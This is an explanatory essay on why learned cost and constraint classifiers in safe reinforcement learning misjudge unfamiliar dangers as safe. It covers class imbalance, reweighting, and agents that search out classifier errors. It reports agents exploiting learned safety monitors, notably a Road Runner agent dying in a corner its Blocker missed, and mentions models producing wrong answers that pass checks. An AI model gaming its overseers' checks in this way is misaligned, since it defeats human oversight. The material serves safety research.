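# Why learned cost and constraint functions label unseen dangers as safe

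## How cost functions are learned and why violations are rare in the data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding what it does well. Reward alone does little to keep the agent out of danger, so engineers often add a cost function, which gives a state or action a number for harm, often 1 if it violates a rule and 0 otherwise. A constraint function does a similar job by sorting states or actions into allowed and forbidden. Engineers can write some of these functions by hand, but others have to be learned by a neural network from examples, which rarely include many violations. With so few violations to learn from, the network tends to label dangers missing from its training data as safe, and an agent pursuing reward will drift towards those mislabeled dangers.

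### The constrained decision process

At each step the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. It chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, written $\pi$. For example, a robot might gather objects on a plateau with a cliff along one side. Its state is its position and speed, and its actions are motor commands. It earns reward for each object it gathers, and going over the edge is the violation.

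Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, simulated an arena without walls, where an agent collects apples and a fall ends the run. They gave a conventional agent +1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Raising the penalty to −5 or −10 did not help, because training then failed to converge.

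Mixing harm into the reward is delicate, then, and many researchers keep the two apart. The standard way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In the form that Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, give, with the budget written here as $d$, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

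Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces, and $c$ is the cost function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later events less weight. If $\gamma = 1$ and a fall by the robot has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the expected total cost is the probability of a fall, so a budget of $d = 0.01$ permits one fall in a hundred runs on average. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the strict version, in which the budget is zero.

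A common solution method multiplies the cost by a weight $\lambda$, subtracts it from the reward, and raises $\lambda$ while the measured cost exceeds the budget. If a learned function $\hat{c}$ replaces the true cost $c$, the algorithm enforces the budget on $\hat{c}$. Where $\hat{c}$ is wrongly 0 along part of the cliff, no value of $\lambda$ will penalize the robot for going there, since $\lambda \times 0 = 0$.

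### What an algorithm can learn about a rule

Nobody needs to learn a cost function for a cliff in a simulator, because checking the robot's coordinates is enough. Unsafe driving is harder to specify. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) points out that a cost function for a self-driving car would have to cover every kind of unsafe behavior, including aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, and account for every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene. Such a function would be hard to write and would take a lot of computation to evaluate. Low and colleagues add that the right cost depends on context. Leaving the lane to avoid a pothole may be fine at low speed, but the same deviation on a clear road at high speed is not. A fixed penalty per second spent outside the lane gets one of these cases wrong, whereas a person watching a recording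 can often still tell whether the drive was acceptable.

So some or all of the rule has to be learned from data. Researchers train at least three kinds of cost or constraint function, which fail in different ways.

A *cost classifier* assigns a cost to the current state and action. Chirra and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that the pair is safe, and set the cost to 1 whenever that probability is below one half. An evaluator, either a person or a program, provides the labels. Chirra and colleagues keep the labels binary because people find a yes or no more intuitive than a number and give it more consistently.

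A *cost critic* estimates the violations still to come. In its usual form it is the expected discounted cost from a given state and action onwards,

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a\Big],$$

and it depends on the policy, since a careful driver and a reckless one face different futures from the same spot. Some critics look only a fixed distance ahead. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, label each state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the run continues without a terminal failure over the next $H$ steps. Their reason is that a slight scuff of the foot may do no harm at once and still bring the robot down several steps later. A longer horizon catches more of these delayed failures, but the critic becomes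 harder to train and can turn over-cautious.

The remaining approach infers a constraint function from demonstrations, without anyone labelling individual states. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as using records of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they obey. If skilled operators always drive around a strip of ground when crossing it would save time, the strip is probably off limits. This evidence is indirect and often doesn't show exactly where the danger lies. As *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) observes, knowing that a trajectory is unsafe establishes only that it contains at least one unsafe state, not which state that is.

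The gap between classifier and critic matters most in what Xue and colleagues call safe-but-infeasible states, or *infeasible states* for short. An infeasible state has zero cost now, but no policy can keep the cost at zero at every later step. Suppose the robot is heading straight for the edge at 2 metres per second, cannot turn in time, and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop ($v^2/2a$). At 1.5 metres from the edge, a perfect cost classifier would correctly label it safe because no violation has occurred yet, even though the robot can no longer avoid going over.

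Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, use a looser notion, the "danger state", from which a catastrophe is reachable within a few steps but may still be avoidable. In their experiments, when they set the warning distance so short that the penalty began only once catastrophe was inevitable, the penalty seemed not to help. Some tasks offer hardly any warning distance. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost at once.

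### Why violations are scarce

All of these methods would be easier with plenty of violations to learn from. The most obvious reason violations are rare is that people avoid collecting them. A crash can damage the robot or whatever it hits, so Xue and colleagues consider large collections of unsafe samples impractical in driving and robot manipulation. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes demonstrations as mostly successful behaviour with limited coverage of unsafe states. When Rahtz and colleagues paid contractors for 160 hours of exploration in their arena, they told them to explore thoroughly while staying away from the unsafe parts. The data include some falls only because the contractors made a few mistakes. Even failures that do happen may not end up in the dataset. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*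 (2026), robotics groups frequently discard failed and nearly failed runs, or label them only coarsely.

*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) presents an exception, a collection of 124,354 robot runs of which 85,969 (69%) are failures. But these are failures to complete a manipulation task, not violations of a safety rule. A robot can miss its grasp thousands of times with little harm, but it can't go over a cliff that often outside a simulator. The collection is therefore evidence that scarcity partly reflects choices about what to record, and weaker evidence that safety data will soon be plentiful.

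A subtler problem is that recording often stops just before the accident. Xue and colleagues describe collecting robot data with a person who stops the robot whenever it gets close to an obstacle. The last recorded state technically satisfies the safety constraint, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. This is worse than a gap in the data, because the dataset now contains an infeasible state labeled safe, with no later states from which a critic could learn that a collision would follow.

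Figures from the self-driving car company Waymo give a sense of how much of the record can go missing in this way. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel who could take over. It counts 47 contacts with other road users, most of them minor. Only 18 of these happened. In the other 29 cases, the operator took over first, and Waymo later found the contact by simulating what the car's software would have done from that moment. Of the eight most severe events, those with an actual or expected airbag deployment, five were simulated. Waymo could recover these cases because it had a good simulator and models of how human drivers react, and it still describes the results as informative but not definitive. Without such tools, a laboratory's data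 would show those 29 cases as apparently safe driving.

The last reason is that a policy stops producing violations once it learns to be safe. Lipton and colleagues described early on how this can undo the learning. An agent typically trains on a store of its recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a cliff, for example, uneventful experience gradually replaces the old falls in the store, the network forgets what it learned from them, and nothing prevents the policy from drifting back to the edge. On a toy problem that Lipton and colleagues designed to show this effect, a standard agent kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it went on learning. Ju and colleagues similarly report that a safety critic's training data shift towards safe samples as the walking policy improves.

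They, like Lipton and colleagues and *Look Before You Leap* (2021), keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. This is effective against forgetting and adds little overhead, but it can only replay accidents that have already happened.

The resulting shortage of "unsafe" labels can be extreme. A training set in which one label is far rarer than the other is said to have *class imbalance*. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, measured it in data from two well-trained simulated controllers. A lunar lander produced about 12,600 ordinary examples for each critical one, and a two-legged walker about 15,600. At the lander's ratio, a random training batch of 256 examples contains a critical one about once in fifty batches. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse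 of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, report that the ratio is often above a million to one for the perception systems of self-driving cars, while the usual rebalancing methods work only for ratios below a thousand to one.

Liu and Feng also show why this rarity slows learning. Training adjusts a network along a gradient, a direction of improvement estimated from a random batch of data. Let $P(B)$ be the probability that an example is safety-critical, and define the rarity as $r = -\log_{10} P(B)$. Suppose ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. Then the usual estimate has at least $10^r$ times the variance of one that uses only the critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng acknowledge that these assumptions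 are idealised, but they expect the variance to grow dramatically with rarity even when the assumptions hold only roughly.

### Missed violations, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

A cost classifier can make two kinds of error: a *missed violation*, where it labels an unsafe state or action safe, and a *false alarm*, where it labels a safe one unsafe. The usual terms, false negative and false positive, are confusing in this field because Bai and colleagues call the critical class positive, while Ju and colleagues call the safe class positive. A false alarm makes the robot take a needless detour and perhaps leave an object behind, while a missed violation can destroy it.

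Accuracy, the share of all examples that a classifier labels correctly, counts the two errors as equal, and with rare violations it becomes almost useless. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 states, of which 100, or 1%, are unsafe, and compare three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Missed violations | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every state safe | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Catches half of the violations | 50 | 50 | 99.0% |
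| Catches nine in ten | 10 | 300 | 96.9% |

The classifier in the top row ties for the best score even though it has learned nothing about the cliff. The one in the bottom row, which most people would want on the robot, has the worst score. Training that only minimises the number of errors ranks the classifiers the same way, unless someone changes the weights or the mix of examples.

Two other measures, recall and precision, separate the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. In the table, recall rises from 0% to 50% to 90%, but the classifier with 90% recall has a precision of only 23%, because 300 of its 390 alarms are false. Precision is far harder to maintain at realistic levels of imbalance. The best lunar-lander model of Bai and colleagues correctly identified 99.18% of critical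 examples and 99.06% of ordinary ones. But with 12,600 ordinary examples for each critical one, the 0.94% error rate on ordinary examples produces roughly 120 false alarms for every critical example caught.

Neither measure covers an *unfamiliar state*, one unlike the training data (the papers say "out-of-distribution"). If nobody ever drove the robot near the northern end of the plateau, the cliff there is missing from the training set and from any test set taken from the same drives. A classifier can then have perfect recall and precision on that test set and still be wrong about the whole northern edge. Chirra and colleagues expect a learned cost function to make errors in such states, and note that the agent keeps entering them because its policy changes during training and takes it to places that earlier rounds of data collection never reached. Rebalancing doesn't solve this, because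 giving more weight to the recorded falls makes the classifier more likely to label states near those edges unsafe but adds no information about the northern edge.

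## Why a classifier trained on few violations defaults to safe

Suppose the robot's drivers were so careful that their record contains no violations. A network can fit that record perfectly by always outputting "safe". Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln(1-p)$ for a safe example and $-\ln p$ for an unsafe one, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a violation. If every example is safe, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 0 everywhere, since there are no unsafe examples to raise it.

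### The best guess that ignores the input

A few violations change this less than one might expect. Take 10,000 examples, of which 100 are violations, and ask which single value of $p$ does best if the network has to give the same answer everywhere. The average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.01 \ln p \;-\; 0.99 \ln (1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.01$, the base rate of violations. The final layer of a classifier usually works in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on that scale the best constant is $\ln(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$. Squared error leads to the same place, because its best constant is the average label.

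A network that starts at $p = 0.5$ has an average loss of 0.693. Predicting 0.01 for every input lowers that to 0.056, so the network can remove 92% of its loss by changing one number, before it has learned anything about where the cliff is.

Now suppose the rule is to stay at least a metre from the edge, so that breaking it does not end the run. A high-reward route passes through 100 states along the northern edge, all unsafe and unlike anything in the data. If the classifier defaults to a violation probability of 0.01 for each state, it predicts a total cost of $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, while the true cost is 100. The predicted cost is well within a budget of 25, even though the true cost is four times that budget. A classifier that rounds its probabilities to 0 or 1, like the one Chirra and colleagues trained, would predict a total cost of 0.

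The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "cost underestimation" for cases where the designer specified the hazard but the predicted state or cost makes it look smaller than it is. It concludes that satisfying a predicted cost limit does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

A trained classifier does look at its input, of course, and it may flag the recorded stretches of cliff reliably. Whether it falls back on the base rate elsewhere is an empirical question. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often do something very similar. Their name for the best input-blind prediction is the *optimal constant solution*,

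$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. The 0.01 above is an example.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, then tested them on data that differed from the training set. The differences included artificial changes, such as noise or blur, and natural ones, such as sketches in place of photographs or skin images from patients in another country. The losses were cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and a Gaussian likelihood for predicting a mean and a spread. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple second classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions came to the optimal constant.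 The trend held fairly consistently across the losses, for images and text, and for convolutional networks and transformers.

Kang and colleagues attribute this default to the strength of the signal inside the network. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by weights and then adds a bias, a number that does not depend on the input. The weights respond mainly to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so the product of weights and features is smaller, and it tends to shrink further in later layers until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues also calculated what a network would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant.

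To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot's classifier computes its log-odds as a bias of −4.6 plus a signal from the input. At a recorded stretch of cliff, the signal is +8, so the log-odds are 3.4 and the predicted probability of a violation is 97%. At the northern edge, the signal is only a quarter as strong, at +2, so the log-odds are −2.6 and the probability is 7%. The classifier therefore labels the state safe, even though it has detected some of the danger.

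For a simplified deep network, Kang and colleagues prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias approximates the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. That condition may not hold when violations are rare. With 100 violations and 9,900 safe states, most of the safe states lie far from any cliff, so the examples closest to the boundary could easily be more evenly mixed. The default predicted probability of a violation would then be above 1%.

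Reversion to the constant also has outright exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the internal features grew larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant under blur, but impulse noise made it predict higher ages instead. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, but they cannot fully explain when reversion happens. The altered digits are a concern for safety because an agent searching for high-reward actions that its classifier will accept is doing something close to constructing such an input.

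None of these experiments involved a cost function or an agent acting over many steps, so applying them to the robot is an inference. A follow-up on language models, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), comes closer because it studied reward models, which score a language model's answers much as a cost classifier scores actions. The reward models were trained to judge whether answers to quiz questions were correct. For familiar questions, half of the answers in the training data were correct. For unfamiliar ones, the answers were all correct in one version of the data and all false in the other. On new unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly predicted whichever label their unfamiliar training examples had carried.

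For a classifier built on a pretrained model, the overall base rate may matter less than the labels on the examples that the model could not interpret. If nearly all the strange states in a safety dataset are labeled "safe", the classifier could default to "safe" even when the dataset contains plenty of ordinary violations.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) also provides some evidence from a learned cost function. In a driving simulation, a cost critic trained on sparse safety labels assigned cost to the final unsafe configuration and almost none elsewhere, even where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles. The placement of the labels is probably part of the cause, so this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar states.

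### Confident errors far from the data

An earlier result seems to contradict reversion to a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0,t)$. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a straight-line function on each. The outermost regions have no outer boundary, so the last straight line continues forever. With two labels, scaling an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$ eventually gives log-odds of the form

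$$\alpha\,(v \cdot x) + a,$$

where $v$ and $a$ are fixed numbers for that region. Unless $v \cdot x$ happens to be exactly zero, the log-odds go to plus or minus infinity and the network becomes almost certain. The sign depends on how the function was sloping where the data ran out. It could produce near-certainty that a cliff is safe, or that a meadow is deadly.

Their measurements are more mixed than the theorem's prediction. Confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs but stayed well above the 10% of a pure guess. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, had an average confidence of 95% on ordinary test images and 83% on noise. For handwritten digits, it fell from 99% to 46%. Scaling up random noise pushed confidence to 99.9%, typically at a factor of about 8 for CIFAR-10. Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have a maximum,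 and the theorem does not directly apply to inputs with such limits.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that both findings are correct in their own settings. High-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and outputs confined to probabilities push a network's output towards a constant. A plain regression network with few inputs and an unbounded output tends to extend its last slope instead. Cost functions can behave either way. A classifier that reads camera images resembles the networks that Kang and colleagues tested, while a cost critic that takes a position and a speed and outputs an expected cost may behave more like the plain regression network. If such a critic's training data included only the southern cliff, it might learn that cost falls as the robot drives north and predict that it keeps falling past the northern edge.

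Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous than a runaway value in one respect, because it looks plausible and so arouses less suspicion. That seems right for cost functions, since a predicted violation probability of 1% looks the same in an unfamiliar state as in an ordinary safe one.

However, extrapolation is not always optimistic. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. In one version, a network predicted the distances to the obstacle and the workspace boundaries after training only on the half of the workspace to the left of the obstacle. Errors in these distances made the planner over-cautious, while repeated violations came from an incorrect model of how the system moves. The network was trained on distances rather than safe and unsafe labels, so it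 had no "safe" majority class to default to. This small simulated example suggests that an imbalance between safe and unsafe labels matters, as well as regions missing from the training data.

### What weights, resampling and thresholds change

The usual response to class imbalance is to make each violation count for more. If training multiplies the loss on every unsafe example by a weight $w$, the best constant in the example becomes

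$$p_w = \frac{100\,w}{100\,w + 9{,}900}.$$

At $w = 99$ the two classes have equal total weight and the constant is 0.5. Copying each violation until there are 9,900 has the same effect. So does discarding safe examples until 100 remain, but this wastes most of the data.

An engineer could also leave the training alone and lower the threshold for an alarm. If a missed violation does harm $C_m$ and a false alarm does harm $C_f$, raising the alarm is worthwhile when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, that is, when

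$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01.

In both cases the default prediction now equals the threshold. Slightly more weight on violations, or a slightly lower threshold, causes every unfamiliar state to be flagged as unsafe, while a slight change the other way causes none to be. Suppose the unexplored north contains 1,000 states, 100 of them unsafe, and the classifier gives all of them the same number. Labeling them all safe misses 100 violations, and labeling them all unsafe produces 900 false alarms. The second may well be the better choice, but it closes off the whole north, because neither remedy adds information about which states there are safe.

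van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared these corrections on medical data, using logistic regression to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant. About 20% were. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected models caught roughly 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Three resampling methods raised the share caught to between 69% and 75% and lowered the share cleared to between 74% and 78%. Simply moving the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect. Resampling did not improve the models' ability to rank malignant tumours above benign ones, and it made them strongly overestimate the risk.

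Inflated probabilities are a particular problem for a cost budget because it adds them up. With equal class weights, predicting a constant 0.5 for each of the original 10,000 examples gives a total cost of 5,000, when the true total is 100. Anyone who reweights a cost classifier therefore has to recalibrate its probabilities before treating them as expected costs.

In deep networks, class weights may stop having much effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly influenced the predictions early on, but their influence faded over 1,000 epochs (full passes through the training data), and for most ratios the result became indistinguishable from unweighted training. *Understand the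 Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on CIFAR-10 images.

The reason seems to be that a large network can classify every training example correctly however the examples are weighted. Once it does, further training mostly widens the gap between the classes, and the boundary comes to depend on where the examples lie and hardly at all on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The effect does not apply to networks too small to fit all their data, because weighting can still change which mistakes they make.

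The early phase of training can last a long time. Byrd and Lipton also trained the language model BERT to detect paraphrases. Such training usually lasts three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show what the weights do in the meantime in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150, and began to tell the rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, all the classes improved together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions eventually reach the same end state.

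So reweighting is still useful for a classifier that trains briefly, but it is less dependable for one that keeps training alongside an agent for a long time. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network weights restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, but there is no obvious way to choose the right amount of either. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), earlier research also found that changing the form of the loss can succeed where plain weighting fails. Sampling extra examples from a separate store of accidents, as Lipton, Ju and their colleagues did, is partly a form of weighting, so that part of its benefit could also fade as training continues.

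In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed many of the cats or many of the dogs from the training set. The resulting networks assigned more images to the larger class, including pictures of other things and random noise, and class weights did not correct this. If "safe" is the larger class, the same tendency would lead a classifier to label unfamiliar states as safe. However, the label mix cannot be the whole explanation, because networks trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs also classified nearly all of the noise as cats.

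### How optimisation magnifies the error

All of these error rates are averages over examples that someone else chose. An agent chooses its own states, and it looks for the ones that pay. Suppose four unsafe routes across the plateau each earn more than any safe route, and the classifier misses each of them independently with probability 0.25. The agent takes the best-paying route that the classifier allows. It stays safe only if the classifier catches all four, so the probability that it takes an unsafe route is

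$$1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68.$$

So a classifier that catches three in four violations lets the agent break the rule about two times in three. With ten such routes, the probability rises to 94%. Even if the classifier misses only 5% of unsafe routes, the probability is 92% when there are fifty tempting ones.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all four routes run along the same unrecorded stretch of cliff, the classifier will probably miss all of them or none, and the probability falls towards 25%. But if the classifier does have that blind spot, extra checks by similar classifiers will not help much. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found a similar problem among language models that judge other models' answers. When the judges share blind spots, consulting more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to get through. It also found that stronger models more often produce wrong answers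 that pass a fixed check. This suggests that a classifier's miss rate against a clumsy robot may underestimate its miss rate against a capable one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a related limit on generating many answers and keeping one that passes a test. If the test sometimes approves wrong answers, more attempts can raise accuracy only up to a ceiling, because they produce more wrong answers that pass the test as well as more correct ones.

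The same problem appears in engineering, where a learned constraint may be part of a larger optimisation. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, explain that optimisers look for extreme points, so they systematically exploit even small errors in a learned constraint and often produce solutions that break the true one. They use separate calibration data to add a margin for error around each prediction, and in their experiments this consistently reached the intended rate of valid solutions. However, their proof assumes that the learned constraint does not systematically favour points where the margin fails, and an optimiser that exploits errors could clearly violate that assumption.

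Reinforcement learning leads an agent to search for a classifier's errors as it trains. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how updates that lower the estimated cost can make dangerous states look safe, so that the agent explores them for their reward. An agent playing the Atari game Road Runner exploited errors of this kind in a classifier meant to block its dangerous moves. The classifier can learn from such an error if someone labels the outcome, but only after a real violation. False alarms tend to last longer because the agent avoids the states that would disprove them.

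## A classifier that imitates a human overseer in Atari games

The Road Runner agent comes from an early attempt to train agents without a single violation. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent and block its dangerous actions, then trained a classifier to do the same. They tried this on three Atari games and chose a violation for each. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, although doing so is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a bird flees a coyote, it must not lose a life on the first level.

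An agent can avoid each of these violations by acting differently just before it happens, so the overseer needs no skill at the game and the classifier does not have to recognise infeasible states. Preventing lost points in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

### From blocking to imitation

For about 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly enough for a person to check every frame and the agent's proposed action. If the action would cause a violation, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Each state and action went into a dataset, labeled by whether the person had blocked the action. Two of the researchers did this work.

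The game then paused while a convolutional network learned to predict the labels from the screen image and the proposed action. Saunders and colleagues, who call this cost classifier the Blocker, trained it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, they gave blocked and unblocked examples equal total weight. They were willing to accept false alarms in order to miss almost no violations, so their procedure was to start with a very low threshold for blocking and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

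Finally, the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. When it blocked an action in Pong, it always moved the paddle up instead. In Space Invaders, it removed "fire" from the agent's action. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so that at least one action was always available. So if the classifier gives a fatal action the lowest score, the Blocker allows it, however low the threshold is.

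### What happened in the three games

Without oversight, the agents committed more than 10,000 violations in each game. With the scheme in place, they committed none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every violation by agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that it had learned the rule, although the rule concerns only the position of one paddle. The Pong Blocker was trained without equal class weights, but Saunders and colleagues did not report results without them for the other two games.

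They also tested penalizing agents for violations without blocking them once training was under way. These agents never entirely stopped committing violations. In Pong, the cause appeared to be the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. An agent that had mastered the game but was still learning attempted about 12 violations per thousand episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its top-rated action. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

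Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying. A well-timed death sends it back to repeat part of the first level, where it can score more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit and kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not detect these deaths, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

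The Blocker had learned from 20,000 frames, and the agent had played through 800 times as many by the time it found the corner. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching randomly for inputs that fool the classifier. The death rate had briefly spiked several times before, but the agent's reward fell during those spikes, so the Blocker's misses then were probably not exploits.

### Wrong labels or an unfamiliar corner

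This could be a simple case of optimistic extrapolation. The top of the screen looks different from the rest, and Saunders and colleagues presume that this is what fooled the Blocker. Their repair complicates the explanation, however. They searched the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the network. The death rate fell by a factor of 20:

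| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Average frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The repair added no new frames, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the early failure. The recorded frames already contained enough information to prevent most of the deaths, but some of them were labeled incorrectly.

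But label errors and extrapolation are hard to separate, because a wrong label does the most harm where violations are rarest. Suppose a dataset contains 100 violations in the middle of the screen and three along the top, and the overseer overlooks two in each place. The 98 correct labels in the middle outweigh the two mistakes, but along the top, two of the three labels now mark touching the coyote as safe. Weighting the two classes equally makes each overlooked violation more harmful. With 165 safe frames for every violation, a correctly labeled violation counts 165 times as much as a safe frame, while an overlooked one counts as a single safe frame.

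The correction could also have worked without changing any labels near the corner. The network may have learned a more general rule about contact with the coyote from cleaner labels elsewhere, then applied it at the top of the screen. In that case, the corner was unfamiliar, and better labels improved the extrapolation. Saunders and colleagues don't report retraining on the old labels from a new random start, or adding correctly labeled frames from the corner without fixing the rest. Either test would have helped distinguish these explanations. Even the corrected Blocker allowed about 100 deaths per million frames, and these could have either cause.

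More recent measurements suggest that label errors are common when people intervene in real time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at manipulation tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, over three seconds. If a late intervention is the only source of labels, the dangerous frames just before it are labeled safe. Slowing the game down, as Saunders and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, but operators can't slow down physical events such as a falling cup.

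Zhang and colleagues deal with the inconsistency by learning a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of one average. Their agent samples several actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted return in its worse outcomes. In a simulated box-arranging task, the trained policy committed no safety violations. Without this cautious selection, the agent committed an average of 28 more violations during training, and its success rate was 13.4% lower. The result supports choosing actions cautiously when labels are inconsistent, but the experiment did not vary how rare violations were, so it doesn't show what happens when there are almost no unsafe examples.

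### How the labour adds up

Saunders and colleagues worked out how much human time their scheme needs. Let $t$ be the average time to label one frame, $N$ the number of violations the classifier needs to see, and $\rho$ the number of frames the agent produces for each violation. The overseer then has to label $\rho N$ frames, which takes

$$C = t \times \rho \times N .$$

In Pong, labelling a frame took 0.8 seconds, there was one violation in every 166 frames, and 120 violations were enough:

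$$C = 0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The ratio was this low only because the agent was a beginner that kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that careful, the calculation would have been

$$C = 0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}.$$

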